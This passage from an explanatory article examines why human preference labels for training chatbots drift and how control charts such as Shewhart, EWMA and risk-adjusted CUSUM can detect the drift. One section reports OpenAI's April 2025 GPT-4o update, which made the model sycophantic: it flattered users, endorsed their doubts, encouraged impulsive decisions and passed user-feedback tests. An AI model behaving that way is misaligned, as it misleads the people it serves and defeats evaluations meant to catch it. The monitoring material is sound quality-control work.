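The overall figure falls by ten points, even though each of the 12 who stayed chooses as before. The same thing can happen when nobody leaves. If the hospital workers' share of the labels drops from 80% to 40%, the average also falls from 70% to 60%. A company should therefore track how many labels each rater supplies, as well as who is on the team.

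Turnover matters more when the old and new raters differ more. The InstructGPT contractors had all passed the same screening test and differed little, but people with different training can disagree far more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had readers compare passages by human writers with passages that an AI model wrote from instructions and examples in its prompt. Readers with a master's degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages for quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour the AI. College-educated general readers leaned towards the AI, with an odds ratio of 1.82. If a company replaced the writers with general readers, its labels would switch from favouring the human passages to favouring the AI ones.

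The two groups' preferences became more similar when the researchers trained the model further on an author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI's passages, general readers by a wider margin. The effect of replacing one group with another can therefore depend on which model produced the answers, so turnover is hard to separate from mix shift when both happen in the same month.

Rater turnover shifts the labels suddenly if a vendor replaces a whole team, and gradually if a few people come and go each week. The shift appears on topics where the new raters disagree with those who left. Each rater's own labeling stays consistent over time, so a company that stores a lasting identifier for every rater can usually spot this kind of shift.

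### A new source of feedback

A company can also change whose feedback it trains on. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

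According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the handling of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

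A little arithmetic shows how adding a signal can reverse the outcome. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and users' thumbs score the flattering answer two points above the candid one. If the thumbs carry a weight of w and the main signal the rest, the candid answer leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

At a weight of 20%, the candid answer is still ahead by 0.4 points. At 40%, it is behind by 0.2, and training begins to favour flattery, even though neither the users nor the people behind the main signal have changed their views. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

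The target values had not changed either, since OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. That makes the episode an unusually clear case of training signals moving away from a written target. The thumbs data's contribution is less clear. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, blamed a combination of changes, and did not report what would have happened without the new signal.

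OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Before launch, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. But a model that has learned to please users will tend to pass a test that relies on their immediate reactions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the numbers looked good. It had no test for sycophancy at that stage.

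A change of source should produce a sudden shift on a date the company can look up. It will probably affect many topics, most strongly those where the two sources' preferences differ, such as personal advice. If the company plots each source separately, both lines may be flat.

### Raters who use AI, or grow used to it

Some raters may pass part of the job to a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) presents a method for finding unreliable labellers in crowds where some people do this. The researchers tested it on labels for offensive comments and comparisons between pairs of AI answers. They simulated the unreliable crowds, so the tests don't show how common the practice is among preference raters.

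A rater who starts pasting comparisons into a chatbot will record the chatbot's preferences, and that rater's labels may change suddenly. If several raters use the same chatbot, they will agree with one another more often, and a company that treats agreement as a sign of quality could mistake this for an improvement. If the chatbot's developer releases a new version, the labels of every rater who relies on it may shift on the same day.

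Raters' preferences can also change because they read so much AI writing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) compared human and machine texts in several languages. Annotators tended to prefer the human text when they could tell which was which, and the machine text when they could not. Among three Russian annotators, the one who identified every news article correctly favoured the human versions, while the two with middling accuracy favoured the machine versions. If practice teaches raters to recognise AI writing, they might come to dislike its typical features. But the study had only ten annotators and didn't follow them over time, and annotators who were better at spotting AI text may have had different tastes to begin with.

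The best evidence of a slow change comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%.

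Turnover does not explain the rise. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter. Later newcomers were also stricter, as the chance that a person's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points a month. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people who share a connection.

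Changes in the prompts don't seem to explain the rise either. When the researchers controlled for language, subject, difficulty and length, it was still 1.57 points a month. They had no record of the prompts' wording, though, so they could not compare votes on identical questions.

The choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the data, but those months had few votes and few models. This is fairly good news for a company that only asks raters to pick the better answer, but less so for one that also asks whether an answer is acceptable. A steady overall share can also hide pairs that move in opposite directions, and the researchers did not look at particular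 qualities such as caution.

The researchers think voters' standards rose as the models around them improved. The data fit that account but can't establish it, because the researchers did not measure how much AI each voter had used, and the models improved almost in a straight line with time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit just as well. Voters were not harsher right after a comparison that included a strong model, so if exposure is the cause, it works slowly. It is also unclear from the votes whether people wanted more from an answer or had become better at noticing its flaws. If people's needs had grown, some of the rise in standards would reflect a change in what the models ought to deliver.

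Arena also shows how two causes can offset each other. Across all models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. This share barely changed even though the models had become much better and the rejection rate for an unchanged pair had risen by nearly 18 points.

### The pattern each cause should leave

Some of the patterns below come from the studies above, but those for strain and for raters who use AI are mostly inferred from how each mechanism would work. Several rows overlap, so a matching pattern suggests a cause for a company to investigate but doesn't prove it.

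| Mechanism | Sudden or gradual? | One topic or all? | One rater or all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix shift | A step with each new model version or set of prompts; frequent small steps look gradual | Mainly topics where the prompts or answers changed | All raters who see the new items |
| Clear cases become rare | Follows the share of clear cases, sometimes within one session | Mainly borderline items in the category that became rare | Most raters who see the same stream of items |
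| Strain | Gradual as distressing material builds up, or after a spell of moderation work | Mainly emotional topics | Raters who share the same conditions |
| Fatigue or a change of mood | Gradual within a session, or sudden between days | Probably all | Often one |
| Turnover | A step if a team changes, gradual if a few people do | Topics on which old and new raters disagree | The average moves and individuals do not |
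| New source of feedback | Sudden, on a known date | Many, especially where the sources want different things | The total moves and each source may stay flat |
| Raters use AI for the work | Sudden for each rater who starts, or when the chatbot changes | Topics where the chatbot and the rater disagree | One at first, possibly many later |
| Raters grow used to AI | Gradual, over months | Probably all, and more in verdicts on acceptability than in choices between answers | Most raters, including newcomers |

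## How does a control chart detect a shift in ratings?

A company can look for these patterns only once it knows that its labels have moved by more than ordinary noise. Factories had the same problem with machined parts, which always vary a little, and engineers solved it with the control chart. A control chart plots a measurement over time, along with the limits of its normal variation. When the measurement crosses a limit, the chart raises an alarm and somebody looks for the cause.

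The simplest thing to chart is agreement on anchor items, which are fixed comparisons that raters judge again at intervals. Suppose the company with the medical chatbot keeps a large pool of answer pairs for which its medical advisers have agreed on the better answer. Each working day it draws 100 of these pairs at random, mixes them into the raters' normal work, and records how often the raters choose the accepted answer. The pool stays the same, so a mix shift in the live work can't affect this figure. A chart of live comparisons needs further adjustments because those comparisons change.

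Exam scoring already works similarly. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how testing programmes slip expert-scored responses in among the ordinary ones. They use each scorer's agreement with the experts to decide whether to retrain the scorer, rescore their work or dismiss them. A control chart adds a rule for telling a bad day from a lasting change.

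### Setting the limits

Every chart starts with a baseline period of accepted data, from which the company estimates what is normal. In the monitoring period that follows, it compares new data with that estimate. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used hospital records from 2001 to 2004 to work out how often newborns scored poorly on a standard health check, then monitored births in 2005 against those rates.

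Suppose the raters agreed with the accepted answer 80% of the time in the baseline period. If their judgments are independent, the standard deviation of the daily agreement rate is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s. The usual version sets limits three standard deviations below and above the baseline, which here are 0.68 and 0.92. Each day, the company calculates the agreement rate and raises an alarm if it is below 0.68 or above 0.92. Each check considers only that day's rate.

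Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. Statisticians measure this trade-off with the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, since any alarm is then false, and short after a real change, when it is the detection delay. With agreement steady at 0.80, the daily rate falls outside the limits on about 0.18% of days, so a false alarm occurs about once in 550 days. Limits of two standard deviations would produce one roughly every month.

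Suppose agreement drops to 0.76, a fall of one standard deviation. The chance of a rate below 0.68 on any one day is only about 2.6%, so the chart takes 38 days on average to raise an alarm. It is slow because it uses only one day's rate at a time. Ten successive days at 0.75 would not trigger it, although a ten-day average should hardly ever be that far from 0.80 by chance.

### Adding up small differences

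Two later charts carry information over from one day to the next. S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) in 1959. It mixes each new figure with the previous average:

new average = λ × today's rate + (1 − λ) × yesterday's average

With λ at 0.2, today's rate has a weight of 0.2, yesterday's 0.16, and the rate from ten days ago about 0.02. Smoothing removes much of the daily scatter. After the chart has run for a while, the standard deviation of the average is √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of the daily rate. Here that is a third of 0.04, or about 0.013, so the three-sigma limits narrow to 0.76 and 0.84.

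The other chart, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, comes from a 1954 paper by the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page. To watch for a fall, the company first expresses each day's shortfall in standard deviations, z = (0.80 − today's rate)/0.04. It then updates a running sum C:

C today = max(0, C yesterday + z − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold, h. The constant k is an allowance for noise, and a day adds to the sum only if its shortfall is larger than k. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects a rise. In *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*, Wan and Keller (2023) advise setting k to half the size of the shift the user wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5 and h is usually 4 or 5.

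The sum restarts from zero whenever it would turn negative. Without that rule, several good weeks could push the sum well below zero, and a later bad spell would have to bring it back up before anyone noticed the problem. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes this weakness in simpler charts that surgeons use, which plot a running total of complications above or below the expected number.

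The table shows both charts over ten invented days after agreement has fallen to about 0.76. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Agreements out of 100 | Moving average (alarm below 0.760) | CUSUM (alarm above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 0.794 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 74 | 0.783 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 79 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 72 | 0.772 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 76 | 0.769 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 75 | 0.765 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 80 | 0.772 | 3.25 |
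| 8 | 72 | 0.762 | 4.75 |
| 9 | 78 | 0.766 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 73 | 0.758 | 6.00 |

On day 2, for example, 74 agreements are 1.5 standard deviations below the baseline, so the CUSUM rises by 1.5 − 0.5, or 1. Both charts raise an alarm on day 10. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm because no day's count comes near its limit of 68.

The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. Wan and Keller repeat the advice to look back to the last point where the sum was at or near zero, which here is just before day 1. After an alarm, Cordier and colleagues reset the sum to zero and continue monitoring.

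### How long each chart takes

Ten days is typical for a fall of this size. The next table compares average run lengths for the CUSUM, published by the software company SAS, with the exact figures for the Shewhart chart. The CUSUM figures assume that daily rates follow a normal distribution, which is a good approximation with 100 items a day.

| True agreement rate | Shewhart chart, average days to an alarm | CUSUM, average days to an alarm |
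|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no change) | 547 | 465 |
| 0.78 | 135 | 38 |
| 0.76 | 38 | 10 |
| 0.72 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.68 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.64 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects small falls much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. It also raises false alarms a little more often, but not nearly often enough to explain its greater speed at 0.76. It raises a false alarm about every 465 days when it watches for both rises and falls, and would raise one about every 931 days if a company watched only for falls.

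Companies can estimate these run lengths without a table. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, chiefly because it is simple. For one sum it is

average run length ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the true shift in standard deviations minus k, and b is h + 1.166. For a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5, b is 6.166, and the formula gives 10.3 days. With no shift, Δ is −0.5 and it gives 938. Both are within 1% of the SAS values.

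The moving average performs much like the CUSUM here, taking about 11 days to detect a fall to 0.76. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated changes in how often doctors ordered bone scans that guidelines did not call for. The moving average detected the change after 5.5 quarters on average, compared with 6.7 and 7.2 for two kinds of CUSUM and 23.0 for the Shewhart chart. The moving average and the CUSUMs could rank differently with a different size of shift or different settings. The Shewhart chart's long delay is consistent with the table above, since the change was small.

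### One comparison at a time

A daily chart has to wait for the end of the day. A CUSUM can instead update after every comparison, using steps that depend on how much each result favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose the company most wants to catch a fall in agreement from 0.80 to 0.70. The step for each result is the logarithm of its probability after the fall divided by its probability before:

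- for a disagreement, ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.405
- for an agreement, ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134

A disagreement is more likely after the fall, so each one counts as evidence that the fall has happened. About three agreements cancel one disagreement. As before, the sum never drops below zero, and the company chooses the threshold, which is 6 here.

If the sum is at zero and the next rater agrees with the accepted answer, it stays at zero. A disagreement then raises it to 0.405, and an agreement lowers it to 0.271. Two more disagreements raise it to 0.676 and then 1.081, and another agreement lowers it to 0.947. Fifteen disagreements in a row would take the sum from zero past 6. In practice it climbs unevenly, because most answers are still agreements even after the rate of agreement falls.

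The average step determines how fast it climbs. After the fall, it is 0.30 × 0.4055 − 0.70 × 0.1335, or about +0.028. While agreement remains at 0.80, it is 0.20 × 0.4055 − 0.80 × 0.1335, or about −0.026, which keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. An approximation based on the work of Abraham Wald, who developed the theory of sequential tests in the 1940s, turns these averages into run lengths:

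- detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + exp(−h)) / 0.0282 = 5.002 / 0.0282, or about 180 comparisons
- interval to a false alarm ≈ (exp(h) − h − 1) / 0.0257 = 396.4 / 0.0257, or about 15,400 comparisons

At 100 anchor items a day, the delay is just under two days and a false alarm comes about every 154 days. The true figures are somewhat higher because the formulas assume the sum stops at exactly 6, but it usually goes slightly past.

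Raising the threshold by one unit delays detection by about 36 comparisons but makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) simulated a CUSUM with a much lower threshold for a change of the same size, from 20% to 30%. It detected the change after only 59 observations but raised a false alarm every 500 to 600 observations.

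Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999) found that a CUSUM chart updated after every item detects changes substantially faster than a Shewhart chart of grouped items. A fair comparison requires both charts to have the same false alarm rate. The daily Shewhart chart takes about three and a half days to detect a fall to 0.70, and its lower limit produces a false alarm about every 645 days. With a threshold of 7.4, the per-comparison CUSUM has nearly the same false alarm rate and detects the fall after about 227 comparisons, or a little over two days, so the company gains only about a day for a fall this large.

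The chart is also slower to detect falls smaller than the one the company designed it for. At an agreement rate of 0.76, the average step is still slightly negative, so the sum crosses 6 only when disagreements cluster by chance. The crossing takes about 950 comparisons on average, which is no faster than the daily CUSUM.

### One chart for the team or one for each rater

A chart that pools all raters' answers can hide a large drop in one rater's agreement. Suppose 20 raters each judge five anchor items a day, and one rater's agreement drops from 0.80 to 0.40. The team's rate falls only to 0.78. The daily CUSUM takes about 38 days to detect that change, and the Shewhart chart takes more than four months. A per-comparison CUSUM for that rater alone would raise an alarm after about 30 of the rater's anchor items, or six working days.

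Separate charts are slower when the whole team shifts together. If everyone's agreement falls to 0.70, a single rater's chart needs about 180 comparisons to detect it, which takes 36 working days at five a day, while the team's chart takes two days. A company that wants to catch shifts in individual raters and in the whole team has to run both kinds of chart and accept false alarms from each. At these rates, the 20 individual charts together would produce false alarms about as often as the team's chart, because they divide the same number of comparisons between them.

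Run lengths are easy to misread when charts use different units. An average run length of ten means 1,000 judgments on a chart that plots daily groups of 100, but ten judgments on a chart that updates after each one. For this reason, Mousavi and Reynolds count individual observations in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*.

### Charts for exam scorers

Testing organisations have used control charts to monitor people who score exams. Wan and Keller cite 2010 work in which Omar charted the mean and standard deviation of ratings to check that scoring stayed consistent. ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, has studied human and automated scorers together. In *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, Wang and von Davier (2014) proposed and examined several ways to monitor scores on a writing test.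 They cited evidence that human raters score inconsistently and differ in severity, which is how harshly they mark. They wanted testing programmes to have a standard procedure for detecting and correcting changes in severity. In *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses*, Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018) addressed the same problem for speaking tests, where Shewhart charts could track human scorers alongside ETS's SpeechRater program.

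Charting human scores alongside those of a fixed program helps separate a change in the scorers from a change in the essays, because the program gives the same essay the same score in January and in July. If average human scores fall while the program's stay level, weaker essays are an unlikely explanation. The comparison fails if students start to write in a way that the program and the human scorers judge differently.

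In exam scoring, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) describe rater drift as a change in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria. A rater's severity matters less when raters only choose between two answers, so charts of preference labels are more likely to detect changes in how much weight raters give to qualities such as caution and brevity.

Steady scores can also be wrong. ETS's guide to human scoring (2010) gives the example of students' height, which can be measured very reliably but is a poor measure of their writing. A chart that stays within its limits shows only that raters agree with the accepted answers as often as they used to, and those answers may be out of date.

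### How a baseline goes wrong

Even a clean baseline is only an estimate. If the company calculates it from 16 days of data, or 1,600 judgments, its standard error is 0.01, and about one time in six the estimate will be too high by at least that much. If the company takes 0.81 as normal, the raters' unchanged rate of 0.80 looks like a permanent fall of a quarter of a standard deviation. According to the SAS table, the interval between false alarms on the downward CUSUM drops from 931 days to 142. If the company takes 0.79 as normal, false alarms become very rare, but a real fall to 0.76 takes 17 days to detect instead of 10.

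*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that good average performance can conceal this problem, since some fitted charts will raise too many alarms and others too few. A company has only one baseline and can't tell which kind of chart it has drawn. Very long baselines reduce the error but don't remove it. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) found that the error still substantially affected a CUSUM's run length with 1,000 baseline observations, each of which would be one day's rate in this example. For a related chart that tracks variability, *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends at least 100 baseline samples, which would be about five months of working days here.

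However, a longer baseline makes it more likely that raters drifted during it. Höhle (2010), in *Online Change-Point Detection in Categorical Time Series*, notes that the usual procedure assumes the baseline data come from a period when nothing was wrong. Suppose agreement slid steadily from 0.80 to 0.72 during the baseline and then stayed there. The company would estimate a normal rate of 0.76 and set its lower Shewhart limit at about 0.63. The chart would take about 32 days to raise an alarm at 0.72, compared with six if the company had used 0.80 as the normal rate.

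Ross and colleagues show how badly a CUSUM can fail for the same reason. They simulated a rise from 20% to 30% using a chart designed to detect a rise from 30% to 40%. Detection took 484 observations on average instead of 58. The chart was designed with 30% as the normal rate, so its alarms after the rise were little more than false alarms. A company should therefore plot the baseline data in time order and look for a slope or a step before calculating any limits.

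The formula for the limits also assumes that judgments are independent. Raters who are tired or hurried may make several mistakes in a row, which makes daily rates vary more than the formula allows. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the effect for a process with a 1% error rate. A correlation of 0.10 between successive observations cut the interval between false alarms from about 29,000 observations to 11,200 on a Shewhart chart and to 12,700 on a per-item CUSUM. A company can check for this by comparing the scatter of daily rates in the baseline with the 0.04 that the formula predicts. If the scatter is larger, the company should widen the limits.

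### How anchor items go wrong

Raters may come to recognise the anchor items. A rater who remembers a pair, or guesses that it is a test, may take more care over it than over ordinary work. Suppose agreement on unfamiliar pairs has fallen to 0.70, but raters recognise a third of the anchors and always give the accepted answer to those. Overall agreement is then

1/3 × 1.00 + 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.80

When raters recognise anchors, the chart can stay at its baseline while the live labels get worse. But if they start to recognise anchors before their other work changes, agreement rises and an upward CUSUM may catch it, which is a reason to watch for improvements as well as declines. The company can also add new anchors regularly and compare them with old ones of similar difficulty. Higher agreement on the old ones suggests that raters have learned them.

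Anchors can also be easier than the live work, because advisers agree most readily on clear cases and a pool of pairs with accepted answers will tend to contain them. Raters' choices on easy pairs change less when their standards change. In the medical example, the fall from 70% to 60% corresponds to a drop of 0.44 in the Bradley-Terry score gap between the cautious answer and its rival. If the cautious answer in an anchor pair is clearly better and leads by 3 points, raters choose it 95.3% of the time at first and 92.8% after the same drop. That is a fall of 2.5 percentage points, compared with ten for the live labels. With 100 judgments a day, the anchors' fall is only about half as large as the live labels' fall in standard deviations, so every chart takes longer to detect the shift from anchors.

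The company can add close pairs to the pool, but its advisers may not agree on which answer in a pair is better. The same three charts still work if the company plots how often raters choose the cautious answer. An alarm then means that this rate has risen or fallen, but without an agreed answer, the company can't tell from the chart whether the raters got better or worse.

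## How can a chart allow for changing prompts, models and raters?

Most labels come from live comparisons rather than anchor items. The prompts and answers in live comparisons change every day, and a plain average of the labels shifts whenever the mix of prompts and answers does. In the medical example, a chart of votes for the cautious answer would raise an alarm if questions about colds replaced questions about chest pain.

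Hospitals face the same difficulty when they monitor surgeons. A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more of them die than an equally skilled colleague with easier cases. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) introduced a CUSUM that compares each outcome with the patient's risk before the operation.

They tried the adjusted chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. They used the first two years of records as a baseline to estimate how the risk of death depended on a standard score that combines age, diabetes and other factors. The estimates ran from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest. They ran the charts on the next five years. An ordinary CUSUM signalled that trainee surgeons were doing unusually well and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared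 after adjusting for patients' risk, because the trainees had operated on easier cases and the experienced surgeon on harder ones.

### Scoring each outcome against a prediction

Let p be the probability that the baseline model gives to some outcome, such as a death. The chart weighs two hypotheses. Under one, the odds of the outcome are p/(1 − p), as predicted. Under the other, something has multiplied the odds by a factor R, which makes the probability Rp/(1 − p + Rp). The score for each case is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is under the second hypothesis than under the first:

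- if the outcome occurs, ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
- if it does not, ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

The chart adds up these scores like any other CUSUM. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give one reason for using odds. Doubling a probability of 0.6 would give an impossible 1.2, but doubling the odds, from 1.5 to 3, gives a probability of 0.75.

A simpler chart could add up observed deaths minus expected deaths. Steiner and colleagues compared this method with likelihood scores, using the same interval between false alarms for both. When the odds of death doubled, the simpler method took an average of 485 patients to raise an alarm, compared with 215 for the likelihood scores.

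### A frozen reward model as the baseline

Höhle extended the method to outcomes with several categories and to paired comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In that formula, multiplying the odds by R is the same as adding ln R to the gap between two scores. One example uses German football teams, which have strengths instead of reward scores. Höhle estimated the strengths of six teams from seasons before 1990, then watched for a drop of 0.5 in Bayern Munich's strength. That drop would cut the team's chance of a home win over Stuttgart from 74% to 64%. With a threshold that would produce a false alarm about once every 100 seasons, the chart raised no alarm through 2009.

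A company can do the same with preference labels. It trains a reward model on labels from the baseline period and freezes it. For each new comparison, the frozen model predicts how likely a rater is to choose the higher-scoring answer, and the chart scores the rater's actual choice against that prediction. If the company kept updating the model on new labels, the predictions would shift with the raters' choices and the chart would never show a slow drift. The football model also allows for draws and home advantage. A company could use similar terms for ties between answers and for any advantage the answer shown first has.

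Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in agreement from 0.80 to 0.70 on typical pairs. The odds of agreement fall from 4 to 2.33, so R is 0.583. The table shows the effect on pairs of different difficulty.

| Predicted agreement | Agreement after the fall in odds | Score for a disagreement | Score for an agreement | Average score after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.917 | +0.504 | −0.035 | +0.010 |
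| 0.80 | 0.700 | +0.405 | −0.134 | +0.028 |
| 0.55 | 0.416 | +0.260 | −0.279 | +0.036 |

The middle row repeats the scores from the earlier per-comparison CUSUM, which treated every pair alike. A disagreement counts for more on a pair predicted at 0.95 because it is harder to explain unless something has changed. The fall in odds raises the probability of that disagreement from 5% to 8.3%, making it 1.66 times as likely. On a pair predicted at 0.55, the probability rises from 45% to 58%, making a disagreement 1.30 times as likely. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.50 and 0.26.

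Even so, a close pair provides nearly four times as much evidence on average as an easy one, because disagreements on easy pairs score higher but are too rare to make up the difference.

No company appears to have published an account of running such a chart on preference labels. The closest practice is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project. The researchers worried about "labeler drift" as new raters joined and existing ones gained experience. In most batches, they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model, and they tracked how often raters preferred each, which stayed about constant. That check uses only comparisons whose sources stay fixed, whereas a risk-adjusted chart can use every comparison.

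### Which choices should the chart count?

Agreement with the reward model is a good measure of carelessness, but it can miss a change in taste. Suppose the reward model gives a 70% probability to the cautious answer in half of the pairs and to the bolder answer in the other half. Raters then come to value caution less, and the cautious answer's score drops by 0.44 relative to the bolder answer's. Agreement falls to 60% where the model favours caution and rises to 78% where it favours boldness, so the overall rate falls only from 70% to 69%.

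To catch this change, the company should count votes for the cautious answer. Then p is the predicted probability that a rater picks the cautious answer, whichever one the model favours, and R is 0.643, the odds ratio for a fall from 70% to 60%. Both halves of the pairs now push the sum in the same direction. The company has to mark the more cautious answer in each pair by the same rule throughout, or a change in the marking will look like a change in the raters.

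### When the predictions are wrong

The chart can raise an alarm because the raters have changed or because the reward model's predictions no longer fit the answers. A reward model is well calibrated if raters choose its favourite about 80% of the time on pairs where it predicts 80%, and likewise at other levels. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps:

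calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |observed rate − average prediction|

A company should measure this on baseline labels that it left out of the reward model's training, because models tend to fit their training data too well.

Small errors in the predictions matter a great deal if they are all in the same direction. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.83 on every pair while raters still agree 80% of the time. With R at 0.583 and a threshold of 6, the interval between false alarms drops from about 15,400 comparisons to about 1,400. For surgical charts, *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* (2019) found that a badly fitted risk model could double the rate of false alarms with some mixes of patients and had little effect with others.

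New answers are a likely source of such errors. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that unless people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers it was trained on. For example, suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 80% of the time. If the baseline labels cover only the first two pairs, the reward model scores A 1.39 higher than B, and B 1.39 higher than C. It therefore predicts that raters will choose A over C 94% of the time. When a new chatbot starts to produce pairs like A and C, raters still choose A 80% of the time, and the chart raises a false alarm after about 90 comparisons.

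The reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* did little better than chance on later batches. A chart based on such a model would raise an alarm at nearly every new batch, whatever the cause.

The company can rescale the predictions to fit the new answers. *WildReward* (2026) does this with Platt scaling, which adjusts the score gap with two constants before turning it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × gap + b)))

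The researchers fitted a and b on half of a test set. On the other half, the rescaled predictions differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3% on average. But fitting a and b requires labels for the new answers. If the raters have drifted by then, the rescaled predictions will include the drift, and the chart will not signal it.

To guard against that, the company can keep giving raters some of the old chatbot's answers after a new version arrives. If the ratings match the predictions on old answers but not on new ones, the baseline is probably wrong, and the company can refit a and b for the new version. If the ratings don't match on either, the raters have probably changed. This test can mislead when raters react to something that only the new answers contain, such as a phrase they have grown tired of.

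*Who Drifted* (2026) applies similar reasoning to systems in which one AI model, the judge, scores another's outputs. Its method runs a second monitor on anchor items with human labels. A change in the model being scored affects only the new items, while a change in the judge affects the anchors too.

### When the threshold no longer fits

Even when predictions are accurate, the false alarm rate changes with the mix of pairs, because close pairs produce larger swings in the sum than easy ones. At a threshold of 6, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 49,000 comparisons if every pair had a predicted agreement of 0.95, and about every 11,000 if it were 0.55. False alarms therefore become more frequent as chatbots improve and the two answers become harder to separate, even if the raters are steady and the reward model is right.

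Wittenberg (*Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, 2022) calculated this effect for more than 100,000 mixes of surgical patients. A chart set to give a false alarm every 7,500 operations gave one about every 4,300 when most patients were at high risk. High-risk patients also made real changes easier to detect. When thresholds were reset to give every mix the same false alarm rate, the chart detected a doubling in the odds of death after 142 operations for the highest-risk mix and 296 for the lowest.

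The company should therefore recalculate the threshold when the mix changes. It can do this without new labels by taking the frozen model's predictions for the latest pairs, simulating raters who choose exactly as predicted, and finding the threshold that gives the desired interval between false alarms. Because the calculation doesn't use the raters' actual choices, a drift in their preferences can't change the threshold.

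Error in the estimated baseline affects these charts too. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, simulated charts whose baseline data contained about 50 deaths. The charts were designed to raise a false alarm every 1,000 patients, but the true figure ranged from 564 to 1,420. Most of the error came from the overall death rate, not from the adjustment for individual risk. Jones and Steiner recommend drawing many random samples from the baseline data, finding the threshold each one requires, and using a threshold high enough for 95% of them.

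### Labels that vary together

The scores above treat labels as independent once the prediction has accounted for the pair. But raters who work the same shift or follow the same supervisor's advice may lean the same way on the same day. The number of agreements then varies more from day to day than the binomial formula allows, which statisticians call overdispersion.

Höhle deals with this by using the beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability itself varies from batch to batch around its predicted value. For a batch of n labels, the variance of the number of agreements is

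n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two labels in the same batch. With ρ at zero, this is the ordinary binomial variance.

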